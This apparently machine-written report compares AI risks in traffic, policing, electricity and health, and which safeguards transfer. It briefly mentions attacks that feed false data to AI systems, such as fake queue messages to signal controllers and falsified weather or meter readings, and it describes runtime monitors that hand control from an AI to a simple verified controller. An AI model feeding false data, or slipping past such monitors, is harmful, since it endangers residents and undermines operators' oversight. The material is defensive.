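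Flashing lights also carry risk. *Safety Evaluation of Discontinuing Late-Night Flash Operations at Signalized Intersections* (2013) summarizes earlier studies of junctions that flashed yellow on the main road and red on the side road overnight. When 12 such junctions in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, changed to normal signals, night crashes fell by 35 percent. A study of 67 junctions in the state found a 27 percent fall. The smaller study had few sites, and the larger one lacked traffic counts. Flashing red in every direction may well be safer, since drivers on the main road also have to stop, but it still relies on drivers to take turns correctly.

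Traffic signals without power cannot even flash, and the evidence on how dangerous this is conflicts. In *The association of Public Safety Power Shutoffs and motor vehicle crashes*, Harding, Tarr and colleagues studied California in autumn 2019, when utilities cut power to keep their lines from starting wildfires. Counties had 7 percent fewer crashes per resident on days with the largest cuts than on days without cuts. After the researchers adjusted for how far people drove on freeways, the estimate changed little but was no longer statistically significant.

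In Houston, crashes at traffic lights rose after Hurricane Beryl knocked out the power, according to *Traffic crashes, injuries at stoplights spiked in Houston area after Hurricane Beryl*. Both findings may be right, because California's utilities had to warn customers in advance, so people could change their plans. Harding and colleagues also counted crashes anywhere in a county, which could hide an increase at the junctions that lost power.

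Stopping is a poor safe state for taxis when hundreds stop at once, and power stations have a similar problem. A generator that disconnects when the voltage is too high protects itself, but the network loses its output. Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025, after a series of such losses. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) attributes the first losses to rising voltage and the later ones to swings in frequency. *Reassessing Clean Power 2030 Pathway Using Real Time Records* (2026) cites an analysis by the engineer Janusz Bialek, who found that some overvoltage protection was set too low and disconnected equipment unnecessarily.

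A designer therefore has to judge a safe state by what happens when most of the cars or generators enter it within the same few minutes, which is a harder test than when only one does.

Cutting off customers' electricity harms them, even when it prevents a worse harm. In 2019, California utilities deliberately cut power to over 2.2 million customers for an average of 46 hours. They had good reason, because electrical equipment had started about half of the state's most destructive wildfires. But Harding and colleagues note that the shutoffs' effect on public health is unknown. A wildfire technology company calculated that the autumn shutoffs prevented more than 600 fires, but nobody has corroborated that figure. An AI that could order shutoffs would have to weigh the harm of losing power against the risk of fire, with poor information about both.

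Switching off a sepsis alarm is harmless only if staff still watch patients as closely as they did before the alarm existed. Suppose nurses used to check every patient every four hours, but now check those without an alert every eight hours. If the alarm fails, a patient who starts to deteriorate waits an average of four hours for the next check instead of two, and the extra two hours can matter in sepsis.

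Staff also need to know when the alarm is off, because nurses can compensate for an announced pause but not for a crash that nobody has noticed. Gun detectors and cardiac arrest alerts carry the same risk of an unnoticed crash.

### How one service's failure reaches another

A safe state in one service can start a failure in the next. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, offered a framework for such links that researchers still use. Penn State World Campus reproduces their four classes in a course on health care systems:

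- Physical: one service needs something material that another produces, as signals need electricity.
- Cyber: a service needs information that arrives over a network, as a grid operator needs readings from a wind farm.
- Geographic: two services share a location, so one event can damage both. A power line and a telephone cable under the same bridge are an example.
- Logical: the link works in some other way, often through human decisions.

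Petit and Lewis (2016) point out in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* that analysts rarely include logical links. The San Francisco blackout is a good reason to include them. Waymo's cars run on batteries, so a map of power lines would not have shown that a substation fire could leave them waiting at junctions. The link came largely from Waymo's rule for dark signals, which the company has since changed.

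Electricity comes before the other services in most of these chains. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites figures from a hurricane after which 77 percent of hospitals' recovery and 93 percent of telecommunications' recovery depended on the return of power. The figures are second-hand, but the difference is plausible because hospitals usually have their own generators.

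Backup power can keep a service running for a limited time, but it does not fully protect it. During the Iberian blackout, data centres kept running on backup power. Data traffic at four internet exchanges, where networks pass data to one another, still fell by 33 to 70 percent, according to *SPARC* (2026). The disruption reached networks in Morocco and Angola. Without refuelling, a Spanish site with only the required amount of fuel would have gone offline four hours before the grid returned. Fuel deliveries go by road, so they depend on vehicles getting through junctions where the traffic signals are out.

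The power network can also depend on the other services. For example, stalled taxis blocked firefighters on their way to the San Francisco substation fire. Grid operators also need communications to monitor and control their equipment, and those communications need power.

In *Modeling Disruptions to Urban Metabolism using Interconnected Networks*, Sharma, Saroj and colleagues (2026) simulated how substation failures might affect a city's roads. They assigned each of 3,658 points on a road network to a nearby substation and removed a substation's points when it failed. After 20 random failures, about 2,000 points still formed one connected network, and some points stayed connected until about 50 substations had failed. When the substations serving the most points failed first, the connected network shrank to about a tenth of its original size after 25 to 30 failures.

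Sharma and colleagues describe the second result as three orders of magnitude (a thousand times) more severe, but the difference in their own numbers appears closer to a factor of two. That would still matter to a city, because an attacker, unlike a random equipment fault, can choose which substations to hit.

The simulation probably exaggerates how completely the roads would break apart, because it treats every junction without power as closed, although drivers can still take turns there. Sharma and colleagues also assumed that every point had signals, including 1,557 where no more than two road segments meet. However, the simulation may understate disruption because it leaves out the jams that form when drivers take other routes. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) warns that models based only on a network's layout can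 mislead, since failures also spread through the way services operate.

Few researchers assess a whole city in this way. *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Challenges in Intelligent IoT-Based Smart City Infrastructures* (Alessa, Alduwayl and Rahman, 2026) found that the more advanced methods usually cover one isolated system, such as a smart grid. The review is not a strong source, because it reports examining 43 papers in one place and 45 in another.

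### What expert rankings add

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked 76 cybersecurity experts to rank nine smart-city technologies. The survey ran from July to October 2020, according to Urgent Communications' *UC-Berkeley survey shines light on cybersecurity concerns surrounding smart-city technologies*. The experts considered technical vulnerability, attractiveness to foreign governments and the impact of a successful attack. They ranked emergency alerts, street cameras and smart traffic signals among the riskiest, and smart bins and satellite detection of water leaks among the safest, according to Route Fifty's *The Riskiest ‘Smart City’ Technologies, According to Cybersecurity Experts* (2021).

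That fits the evidence that signals and cameras need care, but the survey covered only attacks, so a camera system would not have ranked higher for mistaking a snack for a gun when no attacker was involved. Route Fifty's *The riskiest smart city technologies* (2021) reports that 18 experts said in written answers that tampering with traffic lights could cause crashes and gridlock and delay emergency vehicles. San Francisco's taxis later delayed emergency vehicles without any tampering.

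The experts rated insiders and foreign governments as the most effective attackers, and thrill-seekers and political activists as the least effective. Yet in Britain, people with ladders and wire cutters have disabled traffic detectors. A city may face unskilled attackers far more often than foreign governments, so it should not plan only for the most capable attackers.

Skritaite and colleagues' more recent ranking covers power grids and hospital systems, which were not among the nine technologies. Based on answers from around 300 companies and 100 national authorities, it scores each sector on criticality, which includes how quickly society would feel a disruption, and on maturity, meaning how well the sector manages cyber risks. Electricity scores high on both. Health and public administration are in a "risk zone", where maturity is below average and does not match the sector's importance.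 Road transport has low to moderate criticality and moderate maturity.

Electricity's high criticality supports the view that other services depend on it. The lower position of roads does not necessarily contradict the Berkeley experts, because they compared traffic signals with bins and leak detectors, whereas Skritaite and colleagues compared road transport with banking and electricity. Skritaite and colleagues also counted car makers as part of road transport, and those companies' strong security practices raised its maturity score.

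A sector can also score high when some of its sites have weak security. Skritaite and colleagues focused mainly on medium-sized and large organizations, and found that smaller ones had more difficulty with security. The electricity sector can therefore score high despite the default passwords at Polish wind farms. Police and emergency call centres have no separate score. Participation was voluntary, and ENISA adjusted results where it saw bias or large differences between sources. The scores measure cybersecurity in general, so they are of little use for judging whether an AI system makes good decisions.

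### Why the cases cannot rank the services

The comparison relies on well-documented incidents, which are a biased sample. Copenhagen could link emergency calls to a national registry, Michigan had researchers who tested the sepsis alarm, and Maryland had an inspector general who investigated the false gun alarm. A city without any of these could have the same failures and never learn of them. The services with the most documented failures may therefore have better records rather than more failures.

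Few services publish how often they use AI without incident. Suppose two cities each report ten false gun alarms that reached the police, but one city's system raised 1,000 alerts and the other's raised 100,000. Their failure rates differ a hundredfold, yet the news reports would look alike. Waymo's count of the unlit traffic signals its cars crossed is useful because readers can compare it with the number of long stops.

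The services also differ in the kind of evidence available. Much of the research on how AI in traffic signals and power networks can be misled uses simulations, often with a well-informed attacker, to show what could go wrong under chosen conditions. The sepsis figures come from real patients and show how often something did go wrong at one hospital. Neither kind of evidence gives the yearly risk to a city's residents, so the cases cannot show which of the four services uses AI most safely.

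## Which protective measures carry over from one service to another

The cases can help a city decide which protective measures to copy, but they cannot show which service uses AI most safely. A measure carries over if the conditions that make it work in one service also exist in the other. The conflict monitor in a traffic signal cabinet works because the voltage on the lamp wires reveals conflicting signals. A hospital can apply the same idea wherever a simple measurement reveals a danger. For example, an insulin pump can stop when a sensor shows that the patient's blood sugar is too low.

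### Separated networks and one-way data

Many AI systems need to read data from equipment but never need to control the equipment. For these systems, an operator can send the data through a one-way link, such as a cable with a light source at the equipment's end and only a light sensor at the AI's end. An intruder who takes over the AI can't send anything back through the cable.

One-way links, which carry data to a model but not back, suit demand forecasts and gun detectors, which need only the images. A sepsis model also mostly reads data, but its alert has to appear in the patient's record, so a hospital would need a narrow return path that carries only the score. Adaptive traffic signals and note-writing models have to send back more than a score, so one-way links suit them poorly.

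A one-way link protects the equipment behind it but not the AI. In the Swiss forecasting experiment, the false temperatures came from an outside weather service, so a one-way link out of the control network would not have blocked them. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that collecting operational data in one place helps attackers plan more targeted damage, so the copied data needs protection too.

The evidence for separating networks comes mainly from break-ins. Attackers reached the smaller Polish heat plant over a mobile network that let its devices connect to one another. Owners may also overestimate how well they have separated their networks. In 2023, SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, surveyed industrial sites and found a gap between how confident they were in this separation and what they had verified.

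Old equipment is the main obstacle to carrying protective measures from one service to another. In The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026), John Strand, who owns a security testing company, says that some decades-old systems cannot be isolated without serious operational problems. Their owners may have to settle for a filter in front of the old system that passes only the commands the system normally receives.

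### Inventories, access control and logs

An inventory, proper access control and logs carry over to all four services, because all four have networked devices and user accounts, and these measures require nothing else. Operators need the inventory because they can't change the default password on a device they have forgotten they own.

In the Polish attack, changing an installer's default password was enough to save some of the display computers. The US National Security Agency's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) lists inventories, multifactor authentication and software fixes among the first steps to take. The agency reports that it validated its recommended measures against attack plans written by AI and weaknesses found by AI. It wrote the guide for military and defence-industry networks, but these basic steps are just as relevant to a city.

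Inventory tools made for office networks find devices by sending messages to everything on the network, and Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025* warns that this can disrupt industrial processes. The warning is reasonable, although Dragos sells tools for this work. A utility may have to find devices by listening to existing traffic instead, which is slower and can miss a device that rarely communicates.

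Logs should also show which actions the AI took. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend giving the AI an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. If an AI agent changes a medication list under a doctor's login, an investigator may be unable to tell which of them made the change. Logs should go to a separate computer as the system writes them, because attackers can erase records on the devices they enter, as they did in the Polish attack. Hospital and police logs will contain personal data, so they need protection too.

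Someone also has to read the logs and be free to act on them. CISA tested the defences of two organizations by imitating attackers. It concluded, according to Executive Gov, that processes, communication and organizational structure matter as much as tools in catching a breach early.

### Testing on local data and watching for drift

A local test compares what the AI predicted with what happened, so it carries over to another service only to the extent that the operator can find out what happened. An operator can check a demand forecast the next day, but a hospital has to review patients' records. A school may never learn that its AI missed a gun if nobody saw it.

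The more real cases a service handles, the sooner its operator can detect drift. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 sepsis cases a year and its alarm's catch rate falls from 60 to 50 percent. After three months, the alarm will have caught about 125 of 250 cases instead of 150. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large about once in a thousand times.

Suppose that ten guns a year are visible to a school district's cameras, and its detector's catch rate falls from 90 to 80 percent. The detector would catch about eight guns a year instead of nine. But a detector that still worked at 90 percent would catch eight or fewer in about one year out of four, so the district could not tell from one year's count that the rate had fallen. To find out, it would need to stage tests with replica guns when the schools are empty, at different distances and in different light.

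A test should also cover the system around the model. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly or fails safely. Measuring the accuracy of Kenwood's gun detector would not have revealed that a cancellation could disappear from view on a phone. Staff might have found this problem in a drill by cancelling a test alert and checking who still believed it.

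### Checking inputs against a second source

Checking a reading against an independent source can reveal false data in any of the services, if the source measures the same thing and an attacker cannot easily falsify both. A city can compare vehicles' radio messages with readings from sensor loops under the road. A nurse can take a pulse by hand when a monitor shows something odd, and a call-taker can ask whether anyone else has reported the same crash. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses.

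Such checks can fail, as Liu and colleagues' attack on grid meters and the attack on Google's weather model showed. Checks work better when the false value is physically implausible, as many of the voltage readings were in Chung and Zhang's experiment.

When two sources disagree, the operator knows that one is wrong but not which one. If a radio message reports a queue that the sensor loop in the road does not detect, the message may be false or the loop may be broken. A third source could settle it. Without one, the operator needs a rule for what to do, such as returning to the fixed timing plan.

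Some information can come from only one source. A patient may be the only person who knows when the pain began, and the first caller may be the only witness. Hospitals and call centres should not automatically distrust these statements, because most are honest and a delayed response can be fatal.

### The right to switch the AI off

An operator can stop a faulty AI quickly if its contract with the vendor specifies who may disable the AI and under what conditions. This works in any service where the operator buys the AI from a vendor and can keep running without it. Michigan Medicine paused its sepsis alerts during the pandemic, and Hempfield Area High School switched off its gun detector.

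A city's contractual right to switch off an AI system does not carry over to robotaxis that the city does not buy. San Francisco does not buy Waymo's service, so it has no contract that lets it switch the cars off and depends instead on state law and the company's cooperation. A small town that does buy its AI may still lack the bargaining power to change a vendor's standard contract, although several towns buying together would have more.

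### Practising without the AI

A fallback works if staff know how to use it and can keep it going until the AI is working again. All four services have older methods to fall back on, but the surveys suggest many organizations could not use theirs for long.

In SANS's 2023 survey, 56 percent of industrial organizations had a documented and rehearsed plan for running at reduced capacity or by hand during a cyber incident. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, argues that resilience should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. According to The IT Nerd, the report cites another SANS figure: only 15 percent of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The two figures measure different things, and both could be accurate if many of the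 rehearsed plans cover only a short outage or part of the operation.

Recovery often takes much longer than 48 hours. In SANS's *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025), which covered more than 330 industrial security professionals, 22 percent of organizations had a cybersecurity incident in the past year. About 40 percent of the incidents disrupted operations, and nearly 20 percent took more than a month to remediate, though some organizations may have restored service well before they finished the repairs. Because the respondents work in industrial security, the survey is better evidence about power companies than about schools or hospital wards.

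Evidence that practising incident response helps is weaker. Dragos reports that organizations that practise realistic responses to incidents are 1.7 times as likely to say they are well prepared for new threats. Practice may explain this, but well-run organizations may also practise more and take other measures that leave them better prepared. The figure is also based on how prepared organizations say they are, not on how well they perform.

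Copenhagen's dispatchers got regular practice at working without their AI because it was often unavailable during the trial. A city could schedule such practice by switching off its AI call prompts or adaptive signals for one shift a month. If four crews took turns, each would practise three times a year, and the city would also learn how much the AI was helping.

### Human checks

A human check carries over to another service only if enough people are available at the busiest time and their decision controls what happens next. Hiring enough people for the busiest time is expensive, so an operator should also plan for the AI to send them fewer questions then, as Waymo did after the San Francisco blackout.

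A cancellation should reach everyone who received the alert, but some may not read it, so it is safer if the person about to act checks the alert's current status first. At Kenwood, that person would have been the police dispatcher. The same check would let a nurse see that a doctor had cancelled a drug order, or a line worker see that the control room had withdrawn permission to switch off a power line.

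Trials of how much human review helps have had mixed results. Showing alerts to Copenhagen's dispatchers made no clear difference, while patients at MetroHealth got antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw the sepsis warnings. One plausible reason is that the dispatchers were already listening to the call, whereas the pharmacists might not otherwise have known about the patient. A human check is more likely to help if the reviewer has time, relevant information and a specific task.

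### Signed messages

A digital signature shows which device sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. It works if every device can keep a secret key and the operator can replace both the key and the method of signing. Signatures are therefore useful for commands to a substation or results from a laboratory. They are much less useful for emergency calls, because a signature could identify a phone but not show whether the caller was telling the truth. Nor can a signature show whether the contents of a traffic message are true, as the attack on I-SIG demonstrated.

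Signals and substations often keep equipment for decades, longer than a signing method may stay secure. Quantum computers may eventually break the signatures in common use, and recent findings give a second reason to plan for replacing them. Anthropic and OpenAI reported in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They named no algorithms, so the owner of a roadside radio cannot yet tell whether the device is affected.

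Replacing the signing method may require new hardware. A common older type of signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the newer US standards, takes 2,420. If 100 cars near a junction each send ten messages a second, the switch would increase their signature data from 64,000 bytes a second to about 2.4 million. A city buying equipment now should ask whether the vendor can change the signing method later, and whether the device and its radio link could handle the larger signatures.

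### A simple controller that can take over

Independent limits are easiest to add where a simple measurement reveals the danger. The "simplex" design, a form of runtime assurance, goes further than blocking a dangerous command and has a second controller ready to take over. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, explain that engineers originally developed it to test new controllers on equipment where a mistake could be dangerous. It has three parts:

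- A complex controller, such as a neural network, that usually performs better but might do something unsafe.
- A simple controller that engineers have verified can keep the equipment safe.
- A monitor that decides which of them is in control.

Suppose a city has a battery that holds 10 megawatt-hours and must always keep 2 in reserve for a pumping station. Every five minutes, an AI decides how fast to charge or discharge it, up to 6 megawatts. Discharging at the maximum rate for five minutes uses 0.5 megawatt-hours.

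The battery now holds 2.4 megawatt-hours. If the AI commands a discharge of 3 megawatts, the charge will fall to 2.15 megawatt-hours, and the monitor allows it. If the AI commands 6 megawatts, the charge would fall to 1.9 megawatt-hours, below the limit of 2, so the monitor hands control to the simple controller. That controller stops the discharge and recharges the battery to 3 megawatt-hours before the AI takes over again. The gap between 2 and 3 megawatt-hours prevents control from constantly switching back and forth.

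The monitor responds the same way to an excessive request from the AI, whether the cause is a bad price forecast, a poisoned model or an intruder. But if an attacker makes the charge meter read 3.4 instead of 2.4, the monitor will allow the discharge. It therefore needs a meter that an intruder in the AI's network cannot reach. For a similar reason, Nesti and colleagues run the AI and the safety functions in isolated parts of the same computer.

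#### The microgrid experiment

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested the design on a simulated local power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the solar panels' inverter, whose voltage had to stay within 3 percent of 480 volts. The backup was a droop controller, a conventional type that adjusts voltage and frequency as the load changes.

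The neural network performed better in normal conditions. With only the solar panels connected, it brought the voltage close to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the droop controller. Simplex lets an operator keep this extra speed without having to prove that the neural network is always safe.

The researchers set the switching point by calculating a boundary around the conditions from which the droop controller could still keep the voltage safe. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor checked whether the neural network's next command might push the system across that boundary. The researchers tested the timing with a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the monitor switched at 492.1 volts, about three steps before the voltage would have crossed the 494.4-volt limit.

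They then searched for conditions in which the neural network would make a dangerous mistake. From 100,000 starting points, they found eight such conditions with only the solar panels connected, six after adding the generator and five with the battery as well. All 19 led to unsafe voltages when the neural network acted alone, and none did with the simplex design.

This is good evidence that the design can contain a neural network's rare mistakes, but only in a simulator and where engineers have an accurate mathematical model of the equipment. The proof also assumes that the monitor has access to the true state of the power network. Damare and colleagues say the method is straightforward to apply to other inverters, such as those of batteries, but they did not test this.

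#### Costs, and use at a junction

A cautious monitor may remove much of the AI's benefit. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the complex controller's freedom is limited to the region that engineers have certified as safe. A related design, the safety shield, replaces individual actions instead of the whole controller. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can make the equipment oscillate at the edge of safety.

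A traffic signal already has a rough version of simplex, because its conflict monitor replaces the controller with flashing red. A gentler version could use the fixed timing plan as the simple controller. Suppose the AI reports thirty waiting cars, but only one crosses the road loop in the first ten seconds of green, instead of the expected five or so. The monitor could then end the green after the minimum green time and start the fixed plan. This would have limited the phantom-queue attack on I-SIG, unless the attacker could also falsify the loop's readings.

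#### Why policing has no direct equivalent

For a gun detector, the monitor would have to measure whether a student is dangerous. Zheng and colleagues note that a monitor cannot check every property, because some depend on hidden conditions or future behaviour. A student's intentions are hidden and concern what the student will do later.

A school also has no equivalent of the battery's simple controller. Stopping the battery's discharge is safe whatever the AI was trying to do, but a school has no action that is always safe. Keeping the police away could be disastrous if the object is a gun, and sending them could be disastrous if it is a bag of crisps.

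Police can still impose procedural limits, such as requiring a trained reviewer's name on every request for officers. This rule would have helped at Kenwood, but a name on the request does not show whether the reviewer was right.

### "Stop when unsure"

Stopping is a good rule only where it does little harm. Taxis that stopped during a blackout did more harm than that, and stopping a power network usually would too.

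Stopping causes a different problem for a system that raises alarms. If a sepsis model shows nothing when it lacks a blood result, a nurse may assume that the patient is well. Zheng and colleagues recommend that components report an explicit "unknown" or degraded status instead. The screen could show that no score is available and why, so the nurse knows to check the patient in the usual way.

### Fast automatic updates

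An office can install updates quickly because a failed one usually wastes only a few hours' work. The faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024 showed that updating as quickly in emergency services can disrupt them. But slow updates leave known weaknesses open, and AI helps attackers exploit them faster, so the NSA's advice to install fixes promptly is also sound.

Operators can resolve much of this conflict by updating in stages. A city with 500 adaptive signals might update five, watch them for a day and then continue, so a faulty version would disable five junctions instead of 500. Hospitals also need to recheck the alarm threshold when an update changes a model's predictions, because the old threshold may no longer catch the same share of patients.

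### One alarm threshold for every service

The right threshold depends on what happens after the alarm. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is right, *L* the harm that acting on a real case prevents, and *F* the harm of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

The harms in this table are invented, but they show how far apart sensible thresholds can be:

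| Response to an alarm | Harm prevented, compared with the harm of a false alarm | Act if the alarm is at least this likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer looks at a camera image | 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% |
| A nurse checks a patient for sepsis | 200 times | 0.5% |
| Armed police go to a school | 20 times | 4.8% |

In the earlier example of 7,000 school cameras, the detector wrongly flagged one harmless minute in a million, and 1.2 percent of its alarms were correct. At that rate, a reviewer should check every alarm, but police should not be sent until someone has confirmed it. The two steps therefore need different thresholds, even though they use the same software.

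### Secrecy

Keeping a power network's details secret has some value. The attack that Liu and colleagues describe requires knowledge of the network's layout, and CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to protect diagrams and equipment settings because this information stays useful to attackers for years.

The same secrecy harms people who need to challenge a decision. A student handcuffed after a false alarm needs to know who reviewed the alarm and how often such alarms are wrong. A caller whom Seattle diverted to a nurse line has a similar interest in knowing how the prompts work. Police and emergency services can publish error rates, review procedures and test results without revealing passwords or the blind spots of individual cameras.

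### NIST's unfinished guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance for AI in all critical infrastructure sectors. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a short NIST concept note from April, proposes a guide that would help operators choose how to manage risk and tell suppliers what they require. The guide would also try to reconcile terms that mean different things in different fields.

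NIST's *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* gives examples that include several measures discussed here. Robots and vehicles would have redundant safety systems and predictable fail-safe controllers, and an AI that optimizes a process would "degrade gracefully and transparently" while alerting its supervisors. NIST also recognizes that operators have old equipment and limited resources, which partly answers Strand's complaint that such standards often ignore conditions at these sites. However, the note only outlines what the guide should cover, and NIST invites operators and suppliers to help write the guide.

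NIST is separately revising its general advice on control systems. Its draft *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), which was open for comment until November 30, expands the advice on tracking equipment, monitoring networks and "zero trust" (checking each request instead of trusting a device because of its location on the network). The announced changes do not mention AI. NIST says it has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile and is preparing security controls for AI systems.

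A city would therefore have to combine several documents, some of them unfinished. The planned guide would be more useful if it stated what each measure depends on, because a hospital cannot tell from a list of good practices which of a power company's methods will work on a ward.

### Measures and services compared

| Measure | Traffic | Public safety | Electricity | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
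| Separated networks, one-way data | For monitoring, not live signal control | For camera images | For forecasts, not live control | For risk scores, with a narrow return path |
| Inventories, access control, logs | Yes | Yes, with private logs | Yes, if scanning does not disrupt equipment | Yes, with private logs |
| Local tests and drift checks | Yes | Missed guns need staged tests | Yes | Yes, with record reviews |
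| Second source for inputs | Road loops | Another camera or caller | Separate meters or weather services | Repeat tests and bedside checks |
| Right to switch the AI off | Signals by contract, taxis by law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rehearsed fallback | Fixed timing plans | Guards and unaided call-takers | Older forecasts and manual checks | Paper records and regular patient checks |
| Independent limit or simple controller | Yes | Limits on procedure only | Yes | For doses and drug lists, not diagnosis |
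| Human check | For new timing plans, too slow for live control | Yes, if dispatchers see cancellations | For day-ahead plans, too slow for live control | Yes, if staff have time |
| Signed messages | Prove the sender, not the traffic | For alerts, not callers' claims | For commands and readings, if devices can change methods | For results and orders, not their accuracy |
| Stop when unsure | One car, not a fleet | No, silence may look like safety | Rarely, customers may lose power | No, silence may look like health |
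| Fast automatic updates | No, a few junctions first | No, keep a working backup | No, test and schedule them | No, retest alarms when predictions change |
| Same alarm threshold everywhere | No | No | No | No |
| Secrecy | For passwords and network plans | Not for error rates or procedures | For network layouts and settings | Not for error rates or patients' own records |
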